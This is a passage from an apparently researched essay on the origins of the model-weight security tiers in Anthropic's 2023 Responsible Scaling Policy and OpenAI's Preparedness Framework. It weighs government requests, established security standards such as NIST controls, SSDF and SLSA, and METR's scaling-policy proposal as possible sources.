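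The agencies probably didn't get this concern from the community. Nakasone and his predecessors had long described China as the main foreign threat to American intellectual property, and the concern about AI extended that view. Nakasone wanted the United States to keep its lead, whereas Zabel and Muehlhauser, and later Ladish and Heim, mostly feared what a careless or malicious group might do with powerful AI. In the July commitments, the language about intellectual property and trade secrets is closer to Nakasone's. Company lawyers would also write it that way, so the resemblance is only slight evidence that the agencies influenced the text.

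Officials could have told the companies things that no essayist knew, such as which foreign hackers were already trying to break in. A briefing like that might change a company's priorities more than any argument about the future. The contents of the briefings aren't public, so outsiders can't measure any influence they had. But the briefings can't have been what first alerted Anthropic to the danger, because DasSarma and Ladish were both discussing attacks by states in 2022.

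### Which came first, ARC's idea or the British phrase?

The British government came closer than the American one to asking for a scaling policy. It was preparing to host the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, partly to discuss what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer. According to the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, began formal preparations with other countries and organisations in early September.

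That month she also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The request covered nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling" and "security controls including securing model weights". On 27 October the UK Government published its own guidance on all nine, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The government also listed replies from the seven companies that had made the first promises to the White House.

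The guidance on responsible capability scaling contains most of what METR had proposed. It says a developer should assess the risks before building a model, decide in advance how much risk is too much, commit to particular safeguards for each threshold, and prepare to pause if those safeguards aren't ready. Officials recognised that merely possessing some models might be dangerous, because a developer might be unable to stop someone from stealing the weights. The guidance therefore ties security to capabilities, suggesting that a company might need stronger security before even its own staff used a model.

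Officials also added some requests of their own, asking developers to tell the authorities when a model reached a threshold and again before releasing it. They also wanted thresholds specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic's policy was vaguer than that in places. *Responsible Scaling*, by the think tank IAPS, compared the policy with the British guidance, and one of its main recommendations was that companies define risk thresholds that others can verify.

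The chapter on securing weights is much more conventional and relies heavily on existing advice from Britain's cyber and protective security agencies about suppliers, staff training, screening, monitoring and plans for responding to attacks. It includes terrorists and hostile states among the possible threats but doesn't rank them or divide security into levels. It recommends that companies protect each asset in proportion to its value and the risk. A developer that followed this chapter would probably be more secure, but it would have to work out for itself what security a model capable of helping terrorists needed.

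It is not entirely clear from the dates alone who influenced whom. METR's post of 26 September cites a speech and tweets by Donelan about responsible scaling, so she may have used the phrase publicly before METR published its proposal. But Beth Barnes had described most of the idea in a talk released in May, and Anthropic credited ARC Evals with the idea on 19 September.

METR's citation suggests that the government got the idea from ARC. METR says it had been "consulting with several parties" on these policies, and a footnote to those words refers to Anthropic, Donelan and a California state senator. METR doesn't say outright that it had advised Donelan or her department, but this is the natural reading. Paul Christiano, who designed the framework, also joined the advisory board of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce that September.

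The UK government's own account fits this. It thanked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, where Lennart Heim worked), among others, for contributions such as commenting on drafts and suggesting practices. The government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* described responsible capability scaling as a new framework that several companies were already putting into action. The government wrote that six of its nine areas matched promises many leading companies had made in July. Responsible capability scaling was one of the three additions, and in the months between the two lists, ARC was consulting on its proposal and Anthropic published a policy based on it.

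So the British government adopted an idea that already existed. METR wrote that it had designed scaling policies as a step companies could take themselves, rather than for policymakers. It revised that passage in October, after some readers worried that METR would seem to be offering voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, so the statement may partly be a reply to them. But the statement agrees with the other evidence about where the idea came from.

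In one sentence, Anthropic seems to give the government more credit. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, part of its reply to the British request, the company welcomed the government's support for the idea and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. It then wrote, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". "This" could refer to the government's support or to Anthropic's hope that others would follow. The second reading seems more likely, because Anthropic's leaders later described working through many drafts of the policy, and Donelan began formal preparations for the summit only weeks before the policy came out. *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* dates the reply to 5 October, when Anthropic also had an obvious reason to be polite to the summit's host.

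### The executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, 41 days after Anthropic published its policy and 49 days before OpenAI published its framework. Four days before the order, OpenAI had announced that it was developing the framework. The order could therefore have affected the final text but not the decision to write it, unless OpenAI was responding to what it had heard about the order in advance.

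The order required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights, how they were protecting them from physical and digital attack, and what their safety tests had found. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* noted that only a handful of developers were approaching that threshold. The order didn't require any particular level of security, so a company with poor protection would comply by describing it accurately.

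This threshold looks a little like the ones in a scaling policy, but it measures the computing power used to train a model instead of what the model can do. A company can calculate computing power in advance, which suits a legal duty to report, but capabilities are a more direct measure of danger. The order did include capabilities in its definition of the models of concern. Karnofsky quotes its references to models that could make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. But the order didn't match these capabilities to levels of protection.

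President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His administration later introduced a voluntary process for reviewing the security risks of frontier models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI take part, but the government has not published the rules, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

### Community advisers in government

If people from the community were advising governments, some of what looks like government pressure might be the community's indirect influence. Journalists raised this possibility in late 2023.

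In October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics worried that the fellows would shift attention from present harms to speculative catastrophes. Open Philanthropy stressed in reply that Horizon was separate from it.

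In December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting Biden's executive order, including its reporting requirements for powerful models. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biological risks. RAND confirmed that its staff had been involved and said that government departments worried about catastrophic risk had asked it for analysis.

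The second report is more relevant to security, because the order's reporting requirements included questions about model weights. RAND was finishing its interim report on protecting weights around the same time, so the government was getting advice from an organisation that had studied the problem closely. This is evidence that people with community ties had influence in Washington by October 2023, but only weak evidence that they had it in July.

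It's also hard to say which side some of these people were on. RAND's Jason Matheny has ties to effective altruism, but he had also run an intelligence research agency and worked in the Biden White House. He could have learned to worry about foreign spies from either. Neuberger helped craft the executive order, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Rules Can Draw on Approach to Cyber, White House Adviser Says* (2024), and RAND thanked her in its study of model weights, so advice seems to have gone in both directions.

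The evidence is weaker for the July commitments, whose published text doesn't name its drafters. The clearest sign of community influence is the promise to test whether models can "self-replicate". Governments rarely asked about this in 2023, but ARC Evals specialised in it and had tested GPT-4 for it. The White House could have heard of it from ARC, from OpenAI or Anthropic, or from the paper on extreme risks that Shevlane and colleagues published in May.

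Community ideas had evidently reached the White House's list of dangers by July 2023, but there is no similar sign of them in its list of protections. The security commitment involves limiting access, watching for disloyal insiders and storing valuable files safely, which the NSA, a company lawyer or a corporate security chief would have suggested. The argument for including model weights might have come from a community adviser or from the companies, which knew how much they had spent on them.

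### The parts that government pressure can explain

The table compares what the two governments asked for in 2023.

| Document | Date | What it asked for on weights | Security tied to capabilities? | Attackers ranked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July | Limited access, insider-threat detection and secure storage | No | No |
| UK guidance | 27 October | Protection in proportion to value and risk | Yes | No |
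| US executive order | 30 October | Reports on who has them and how companies protect them | No, the trigger was computing power | No |

Only the White House commitments came before Anthropic's policy. They can explain some of the ASL-2 measures but not the much longer list at ASL-3. I think they did more to turn the ASL-2 measures into a public promise than to originate them.

Governments probably had a small, indirect influence on the ranking of attackers. Neither government published such a ranking, but officials had been warning companies about hostile states, and RAND consulted government specialists for its study. Those who had worked in counter-intelligence would have been used to distinguishing a criminal gang from a foreign spy service. Their experience may have helped RAND decide what each kind of attacker could do, and Anthropic relied on RAND's work.

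Government influence explains the link between security and capability less well than it explains any other part of the commitments. Anthropic didn't say which government proposals it had in mind or what it had taken from them. The British guidance is the only proposal that clearly contains the link, but it came out five weeks after Anthropic's policy and drew on advice from ARC.

Government pressure better explains the decision to publish. The White House had already obtained promises to disclose safety procedures, and the British government was asking for complete policies. A summit also gave companies a date to work towards and an audience of ministers. Anthropic might well have published anyway, because it wanted competitors to copy its policy, but the summit may have affected the timing. The case is stronger for OpenAI, which announced its framework in a document written for the summit.

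Even so, the British request was not enough to get every company to adopt a scaling policy. All seven published something in response, but five still had no such policy at the end of the year.

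## How much of the content was already standard security practice?

The White House asked companies for three measures to protect model weights, and Anthropic promised dozens. Security professionals had been recommending most of these measures for years. Anthropic listed its measures in fourteen bullet points at the end of its policy and cited a forthcoming RAND report as the source. Nine of the fourteen contain nothing specific to AI.

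### The standards behind the list

Anthropic named some existing standards outright and referred to other common practices in passing:

- The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a set of practices for writing software with fewer flaws and protecting it from tampering. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version in April 2020. Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson (2022), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, wrote that their update "does not introduce new practices", because they had collected it from established guidance.
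- Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a scheme for showing that nobody has altered a program between writing and delivery. Google, in *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021), based it on a system it had used internally for more than eight years.
- SOC 2 is a report by an independent accountant on a company's controls over security and privacy. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the American accountants' institute introduced this family of reports in 2011.
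- Zero trust means checking users and devices wherever they are, instead of trusting anyone who is on the office network. Ali (2020), in *Evaluating the Latest Zero Trust Architecture from NIST*, traces the term to John Kindervag, an industry analyst, in 2010.
- Insider-risk programmes look for employees who might steal or leak secrets. President Obama ordered US agencies with classified networks to set them up in October 2011, after the WikiLeaks disclosures.
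- Penetration testing means asking someone to break into your systems and report how they did it. The US military was using "tiger teams" for this by the early 1970s.
- Bug bounties are rewards for outsiders who report security flaws. The browser company Netscape started offering them in 1995.

NIST has also published a general catalogue of security measures since 2005. The fifth revision, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is 492 pages long. NIST wrote it mainly for government systems, but any company may use it. The threats it lists include foreign intelligence services. Someone who had never heard an argument about dangerous AI could have compiled most of Anthropic's list from this catalogue.

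Anthropic also had ordinary reasons to adopt these practices. Business customers often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report before they hand over their data. In its July 2023 post, Anthropic pointed out that after a 2021 executive order, software companies had invested heavily in meeting the SSDF to keep their federal contracts. It added that AI developers already benefited from some of these standards because they rented computers from cloud companies that followed them. Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, had come from Google, which proposed SLSA and was an early adopter of zero trust.

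The age of zero trust also weakens one apparent link to the community. In her 2022 podcast interview, Nova DasSarma recommended checking people's identity at every step, and Anthropic promised zero-trust security in its 2023 policy. But the idea was already twelve years old when she recommended it.

### Sorting the measures

The table sorts the main measures by whether they were standard before 2023, adapted to AI, or hard to explain without a fear of catastrophe. The counterpart is in NIST's catalogue unless the third column names another source.

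| Measure in Anthropic's policy | Level | Closest earlier counterpart | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reviews of suppliers | ASL-2 | Supplier assessments | Standard |
| Visitor logs and office access controls | ASL-2 | Visitor access records | Standard |
| Security training and incident response | ASL-2 | Awareness training, incident handling | Standard |
| Insider-risk programme, with access tied to job roles | ASL-2 | Insider threat programme, role-based access | Standard |
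| Access only from approved devices | ASL-2 | Zero trust | Standard |
| Outside audits and bug bounties | ASL-2 | SOC 2, Netscape's bounties | Standard |
| Software inventory, secure build process and signed software | ASL-3 | SSDF, SLSA, signed components | Standard |
| Sweeps of the premises for intrusions | ASL-3 | Surveys for hidden surveillance devices | Standard |
| Multi-party controls | ASL-3 | Dual authorisation, two-person review in SLSA | Standard |
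| Only approved software on staff computers | ASL-3 | Authorised software lists | Standard |
| Penetration tests, a red team and honeypots | ASL-3 | Penetration testing, red team exercises, decoys | Standard |
| Rules on where copies of the weights may exist | ASL-2 and ASL-3 | Access control, prevention of data theft | Adapted to AI |
| Monitoring for attempts to copy a model through its outputs | ASL-2 | Data mining protection | Adapted to AI |
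| Access to weights through managed interfaces | ASL-3 | Least privilege | Adapted to AI |
| Limits on how often each set of credentials can run a model | ASL-3 | Data mining protection | Adapted to AI |
| Secrecy over training methods | ASL-3 | "Need to know" rules, trade secrets | Borderline |
| Stronger security once a model could help with bioweapons or act autonomously | ASL-3 | Government classification, in part | Catastrophe-based |
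| A pause in training when security falls short | All | Authorisation to operate, in part | Catastrophe-based |

The catastrophe-based rows and the rule about training methods come from the body of the policy. Every item in the appendix is either standard or adapted.

The catalogue is 492 pages long, though, so finding a counterpart is easy. A counterpart shows that a measure was available, not that ordinary companies used it. NIST sorts its controls into low, moderate and high baselines according to how much harm a security failure would do. In the listing by myctrl.tools, *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, penetration testing is required only in the high baseline, and red team exercises don't appear in any of the three. Anthropic promised both, so it was choosing some of the catalogue's more demanding measures.

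Existing standards explain which security measures Anthropic chose much better than why it committed to so many so soon. The same standards were available in early 2022, when Anthropic's security staff consisted of two part-timers, as Jeffrey Ladish recalled. By September 2023, the company had promised to put all the measures in place before training any model with ASL-3 capabilities, which it thought its next generation of models might have. A growing business with valuable models might make that promise, and so might one whose founders were worried about theft.

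### Old defences for a new kind of file

The measures in the adapted group are mostly familiar controls applied to weights. At ASL-2, Anthropic promised strict rules on copying weights within its network and said it would store them only on approved systems. At ASL-3, staff would work with the weights through a managed interface, so researchers could run experiments on a model but not download it. Companies already used similar arrangements for customer databases.

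An attacker can copy a model by sending it a very large number of prompts and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Databases have a similar weakness, since someone who isn't allowed to download one may be able to reconstruct it from enough queries. NIST calls the defence against this "data mining protection", and it includes limiting how many queries a user can make. Anthropic's limit on how often each set of credentials can run a model is much the same. The limit also has an obvious commercial use, because a competitor could use distillation to make a cheap imitation of the model.

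A security engineer who understood how language models work could have made all of these adaptations. In July 2023, Anthropic encouraged NIST to extend its *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF) to cover AI model development. NIST has since published a supplement that does so, as it announced on the SSDF page. An ordinary standards body therefore made such adaptations too, although later.

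The most distinctive defence, limiting how fast data can leave a developer's systems, is missing from the 2023 list. Anthropic reported using these "egress bandwidth controls" when it activated ASL-3 in 2025. If the weights take up a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to get them out, which would give someone time to notice. The same limit would be nearly useless for protecting a password or a short document. NIST's catalogue includes preventing data theft in general, but this defence relies on the weights being so large.

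### Is secrecy about training methods ordinary?

Anthropic promised to share its training techniques and model settings only with employees who needed to know them. Governments have long handled secrets this way. The British government's *Government Security Classifications* (2018) restricts sensitive information to people with a genuine "need to know". A company also has a commercial reason to do the same, since a rival that learns a better training method can skip many expensive experiments.

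But Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid spreading dangerous models and empowering bad actors. It had already started classifying its data, and it aimed to finish dividing up access to its code before it reached ASL-3. That deadline fits the stated reason better than the commercial one, because a valuable method is worth hiding whether or not the next model is dangerous. However, dividing up access slows research, so a purely commercial company might also put it off for as long as it could. The measure is standard, but the fear of catastrophe probably affected when Anthropic planned to complete it.

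### What a company guarding only its revenue would do

Weights are a natural trade secret, because they are expensive to produce and easy to copy. American law also gives companies a reason to guard them, because it protects information as a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that left its weights unprotected could lose the right to sue whoever took them.

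Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $50 million in lost business. If better security reduced the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%, it would prevent an expected loss of $4 million a year, and this motive would justify spending up to that much each year. With figures like these, a company could justify most of Anthropic's ASL-2 list. It might also justify much of the ASL-3 list if its models were valuable enough.

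The same reasoning rarely justifies a pause. Suppose the developer's security isn't ready, stopping training for six months would cost it $100 million in profit, and theft would cost it $50 million. The developer would lose less by carrying on, even if theft were certain. Theft costs the owner less than one might expect because the owner still has the weights and can keep selling access to the model. A criminal or spy agency that stole them might also struggle to compete openly for customers. If the thief used the model to help make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who had never done business with the developer.

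Anthropic promised to pause anyway, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. It planned to limit the cost by keeping its existing models available to its partners during a pause. But it also agreed to consider deleting a model's weights if the model passed a threshold during training before the right security was in place. A company worried only about a competitor copying its most valuable property would not destroy that property.

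Anthropic's less noticed rule for moving a model to a lower safety level is even harder to explain by revenue. The company measured a model's danger against what people could already do without advanced AI. It wrote that a model might therefore move down from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available elsewhere. Better vaccines could thus lower the security requirement without making the weights any less valuable to Anthropic. The company also ruled out moving a model down just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, although its own model would be worth less once competitors had caught up.

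Anthropic has a real financial incentive to protect its reputation, and it might not survive the lawsuits if terrorists used a stolen Claude to kill thousands of people. But that incentive doesn't fit Anthropic's choice of risks very well. The policy covers only disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic left misinformation and bias to its other work, though in 2023 these were much more likely to embarrass an AI company.

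A better answer is that Anthropic gave up little by making the promise. It could help the company recruit people and reassure regulators, and the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Commercial interest could therefore explain why a company would make such a promise in public, but not why it would keep it or where the idea came from. A company looking for good publicity could have chosen something much simpler than a rule linking bioweapons tests to the storage of model weights.

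### Were the tiers borrowed as well?

Anthropic's numbering came loosely from biosafety levels, but security specialists had also been using graded levels for years. SLSA originally had four levels. The first required a developer to record how it built a piece of software, and the fourth required two people to review every change. Google described the lower levels as milestones that a project could reach one at a time. Anthropic listed SLSA among its ASL-3 measures without specifying a level. SLSA's levels describe how confident a customer can be in the software, whereas Anthropic's describe which attackers its defences should stop.

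Factories and power companies had a closer precedent. The International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC, has a security standard for industrial control systems with four levels, SL1 to SL4, which match defences to the strength of the attacker. IEC published the part with the detailed requirements in 2013. A chart by ISAGCA, an industrial cybersecurity group, sets out the levels:

| IEC level | What it protects against |
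|---|---|
| SL1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| SL2 | Attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| SL3 | Attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation |
| SL4 | Attackers with sophisticated means, extended resources, specialist skills and high motivation |

RAND later used the same abbreviation for its own levels and also ranked attackers by their resources and skill. The resemblance is suggestive, but "security level" is such an obvious name that two teams could easily have chosen it independently.

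The British government's classification scheme, in force since April 2014, is closer still. Its lowest tier, OFFICIAL, is meant to protect against the threats a large private company faces, including individual hackers and most criminals. SECRET is meant for determined attackers, such as highly capable crime groups and some states. TOP SECRET is meant for advanced states that make stealing the information a priority and spend heavily on it over a long period. The government wanted OFFICIAL information to be safe from "opportunist attack", and Anthropic designed ASL-2 to stop "opportunistic attackers".

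No document shows Anthropic borrowing from the British scheme, but it did look at the American one. Its sketch of ASL-4 suggested protecting software to roughly the standard the US government uses for Top Secret intelligence. RAND also interviewed government specialists, so government practice probably influenced the ranking of attackers, even if nobody copied it from a particular document.

Linking security to danger also has a precedent in government classification. Under the British scheme, officials classify a document by what could happen if the wrong person got it, and one ground for TOP SECRET is that a leak could "lead directly to widespread loss of life". Anthropic asked much the same question about a model. But where the British scheme calls for protection against the most capable states if a leak could cause mass deaths, Anthropic aimed mainly to keep out non-state attackers at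 ASL-3, because it expected AI to make them more dangerous first.

The pause has a partial precedent too. A senior official has to authorise a US government system before it starts operating, a step included in NIST's catalogue. The official can refuse if the security is too weak, but can also accept the risk. Other graded schemes are similarly flexible. IEC lets the operator of an old machine that can't meet a requirement use a different safeguard, and British departments can go below the baseline if their circumstances justify it. Anthropic's rule was stricter, since the company would have to stop developing the model until its security was strong enough.

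Most of Anthropic's policy would have been familiar to a government security officer who believed that a commercial chatbot might soon help someone kill thousands of people. In 2023, few people in corporate security were planning for that possibility, and no standard they used called for it.

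## Does the same explanation fit OpenAI's Preparedness Framework?

OpenAI published its scaling policy on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. The policy tied security to what a model can do, as Anthropic's had, and linked to METR's proposal. But much of the explanation for Anthropic's security tiers doesn't fit OpenAI's policy. OpenAI set a single security tier, didn't state which attackers that tier should stop, and left nearly all the details to its own security team.

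### A promise less than a page long

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracks four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. It grades each as low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, "high" means a model could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a threat, or help an expert develop a new one.

OpenAI gives each model two sets of grades. The pre-mitigation grades cover what the model could do without its safeguards, including after extra training for a harmful task, and the post-mitigation grades cover the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI uses the post-mitigation grades to decide whether to release a model and the pre-mitigation grades to decide how well to guard it, which makes sense because a thief could remove the safeguards. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about ASL-3.

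OpenAI called its promise about security "Asset Protection". It applies once a model reaches "high" pre-mitigation risk in any category, or once OpenAI forecasts that it will. By the time the model gets there, OpenAI must have hardened its security so that nobody can get round the safeguards by stealing the model. The security team assesses what this takes and implements it. OpenAI listed three things that it "might require":

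- more compartmentalisation, including a short list of people with access to weights and research secrets, and a strict approval process;
- running the model only in restricted environments with strong technical controls;
- giving information security a higher priority.

The last item is hardly a measure. Anthropic listed its measures in fourteen bullet points and credited RAND, whereas OpenAI credited nobody for its security measures. RAND's interim report had come out that autumn, so OpenAI could have used it, and someone there may well have read it. But OpenAI's clause doesn't share the distinctive wording that links Anthropic's list to RAND's.

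Attackers appear only in two worked examples at the end of the framework. In one, a model reaches "high" for persuasion, and OpenAI has to prevent theft by "relevant actors", probably including foreign disinformation groups. In the other, the company forecasts a "critical" risk of cyberattacks and has to guard against every newly relevant attacker. OpenAI would therefore ask who might misuse a particular model, much as Anthropic seems to have done when it chose which thieves ASL-3 should stop. But Anthropic published its answer in advance, while OpenAI planned to decide case by case. OpenAI's approach is more flexible, but it gives outsiders no standard to check the company against.

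In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR says it found that every policy it first compared, including OpenAI's, promised to protect weights from "increasingly sophisticated adversaries". That is a generous reading of OpenAI's 2023 text, because only those two examples support it. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the document as better than expected, but he found it very vague in several places and thought it relied on the company honouring its spirit.

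OpenAI also didn't state what would happen if its security wasn't ready in time, whereas Anthropic promised to pause training. OpenAI promised to stop developing a model further if its post-mitigation risk was critical, but it planned to measure that risk by retesting the model with its safeguards on. Such a test can't show whether someone could steal the weights. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI called this way of judging safeguards "flawed".

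### Whose wording is it?

The table compares OpenAI's framework with the two documents it most resembles.

| Feature | METR's post, September 2023 | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | OpenAI's framework, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Containment" for the risks of possessing a model, "deployment" for the risks of using it | Similar distinction, different words | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophe includes damage of hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Yes | Yes |
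| Tests at set increases in effective compute | No | Every fourfold increase | Every twofold increase |
| Autonomous "replication" and "adaptation" | Yes | Replication only | Yes |
| Compartmentalisation of research secrets | No | Yes | Yes, as something security might require |
| A pause if security is too weak | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Attackers ranked | No | Yes | No |

The first row is the best evidence that OpenAI borrowed from Anthropic. Anthropic had said that deployment risks arise from "active use" of a model and containment risks from "merely possessing" one. OpenAI wrote that containment measures reduce risks "related to possession" and that deployment mitigations reduce risks "from active use". "Containment" is an unusual word for protection against theft, and two companies working separately would be unlikely to pair it with "deployment" and explain both terms in nearly the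 same way.

The next two rows are weaker evidence. Anyone putting a figure on catastrophe has only a few round numbers to choose from. Several of Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so the companies shared some vocabulary, which may have included "effective compute". OpenAI used the term without defining it, as if its readers already knew it.

OpenAI required more frequent testing. If a company increased a model's effective compute sixteenfold, it would run two rounds of tests under Anthropic's rule and about four under OpenAI's. Anthropic had suggested testing after every doubling at its higher safety levels, so OpenAI may have borrowed that interval, but doubling is also an obvious choice. Compartmentalisation is even weaker evidence of borrowing, because governments had practised it for decades.

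The phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" points to METR instead. It was METR's name for a model's ability to spread and survive on its own. OpenAI used the phrase in its October 2023 update for the UK summit, and the framework includes replication and adaptation under model autonomy. METR's staff had tested whether GPT-4 could replicate before its release, so OpenAI could have learned the phrase by working with them.

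OpenAI was a little evasive about its influences. In the framework, it recognised other organisations for "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies" and linked those words to METR's post. But METR had published a proposal, and the only developer with such a policy was Anthropic, which OpenAI didn't name. Anthropic's leaders expected that companies would rather take the idea from a third party than from a competitor, and OpenAI's choice of link fits that expectation. However, OpenAI credited the other organisations only for publishing policies and didn't say it had taken anything from them.

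OpenAI also avoided the name "responsible scaling", explaining in the October update that it didn't suit the framework because a model's capabilities can jump without a large increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. Both METR and Anthropic had already defined "scaling" to include such improvements, so the disagreement was only about the label. The explanation still shows that OpenAI expected people to see its framework as the same kind of document.

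OpenAI also had an internal precedent, a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft that had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability threshold. The board's first case was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, six months before METR's post. OpenAI wrote in the October update that lessons from that review would inform the framework. So the company didn't need METR to think of thresholds. But the board had no say over whether to train a model, only over whether to release it, and OpenAI didn't describe it as setting security requirements. METR and Anthropic are therefore more likely to have influenced the rule that a more dangerous model needs better security.

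METR had written in September that it hoped more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and OpenAI published its framework less than three months later. METR may have known that OpenAI was interested, or it may just have been optimistic.

OpenAI's clause resembles METR's and Anthropic's documents much more than it resembles the security essays. Ladish and Heim had asked for an extraordinary effort against state hackers, but the clause mentions neither states nor any unusual level of effort. If the essays affected it at all, they probably did so through METR, Anthropic or individual employees. Some OpenAI staff had read the 2019 essay in draft, but someone who hadn't read it could have written the same clause.

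### Who wrote the security clause?

OpenAI didn't say who wrote the framework, but it put the Preparedness team in charge of the technical work and of keeping the document up to date. The team's head, Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist from MIT, submitted a written statement to a US Senate forum on 6 December. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023) lists the same five elements that OpenAI published twelve days later, and several sentences are nearly identical. He or his team very probably drafted much of the framework.

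Mądry's statement comes closest to publicly linking a named person to the security clause. He wrote that OpenAI would set thresholds "that trigger changes to our security, development, and deployment processes", but didn't explain where the idea came from. He also wrote that he wanted to move discussion of catastrophic risk from hypothetical scenarios to measurements, which is closer to the concerns of test designers than to those of the essayists.

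OpenAI may have added the clause fairly late. In the October update, it outlined the framework as tests, monitoring, oversight and a "spectrum of actions" against catastrophe. It described its protection of weights in a separate section, without linking it to capabilities. The measures there were ordinary: outside audits, attempts to break into its own systems, and rewards of $200 to $20,000 for people who reported flaws. OpenAI also wrote that it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft.

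OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* (2023), a post from about the same time, came a little closer, since one of its questions was how malicious actors might use the company's weights if they stole them. By 6 December, Mądry was describing thresholds that would change the company's security.

Between October and December, OpenAI could read METR's post, Anthropic's policy, and the British government's guidance, which tied security to capabilities and came out the day after OpenAI's update. Any of these might have prompted the security clause, or OpenAI might have planned it all along and left it out of a short summary. The October update shows that the summit gave OpenAI an occasion to announce the framework, but it doesn't connect the summit to the clause.

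The clause gives the security team the job of deciding what protection a dangerous model needs, and the name "Asset Protection" is a common phrase in corporate security. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, said in 2024 that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". If so, OpenAI had controls to build on and people who knew how to extend them. But Knight was speaking about security in general, and no published account shows that he or his team wrote the clause.

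OpenAI had many links to the community. Holden Karnofsky sat on its board from 2017 to 2021, and Paul Christiano had worked there. Jade Leung worked there in 2023 and had co-written the May paper that called for stronger security around dangerous models. Of these three, she is the most likely to have brought the idea into the framework, but there is no public evidence that she did.

Two directors with ties to effective altruism, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board in November 2023 after it tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI published the framework less than four weeks later but had announced it before the dispute, so the dispute can't explain why the company started writing it. As directors, Toner and McCauley could have asked for stronger security, but no published account connects them to the clause either.

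### A theft at OpenAI in early 2023

OpenAI had a more direct reason to worry about security. Early in 2023, a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* report, made the breach public more than a year later.

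OpenAI executives told employees about the hack at a meeting in April 2023. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker hadn't taken any information about customers or partners. They didn't inform the FBI either, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and therefore not a threat to national security.

Some employees took the breach more seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. He had previously worked for the FTX Future Fund, an effective altruist grant-maker. Fortune (2024) reported that the breach led him to write the memo, while the *Times* reported only that he sent it afterwards. Neither dated the memo, so it isn't clear whether the board received it before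 the framework came out.

The memo is the nearest equivalent at OpenAI to the security essays. A person with community ties made much the same argument about states and sent it to directors who could overrule the company's leadership. The breach exposed research secrets rather than weights, and OpenAI later listed "algorithmic secrets" among the things it might need to restrict.

However, neither news report mentions the framework. Anthropic had already promised to restrict knowledge of its training techniques, so OpenAI could have followed its example or taken standard advice. The clause doesn't mention China or any other state, the main subject of Aschenbrenner's memo. OpenAI's security team presumably still remembered the breach eight months later, which may explain why the company was receptive to a security requirement, but it doesn't explain why the requirement depends on a model's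 capabilities.

### Did OpenAI ever rank its attackers?

OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025 and made the security requirements much more detailed. The earlier version described what hardening "might require", while the revision lists practices that OpenAI "will require" for models with High capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes layered defences, zero trust, access limited by job role, round-the-clock background monitoring, simulated attacks, outside audits, and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. The appendix containing this list describes its contents as illustrative, not definitive, so it's hard to tell how firm these requirements are.

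Nearly all of this is standard practice, and OpenAI presented it that way. It named the international standard ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST's catalogue of controls, and FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. It promised to defend against "external and internal adversaries" but didn't rank them or cite RAND. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of developers' policies, listed "RAND-based security controls" for Google DeepMind but layered security, zero trust and access management for OpenAI.

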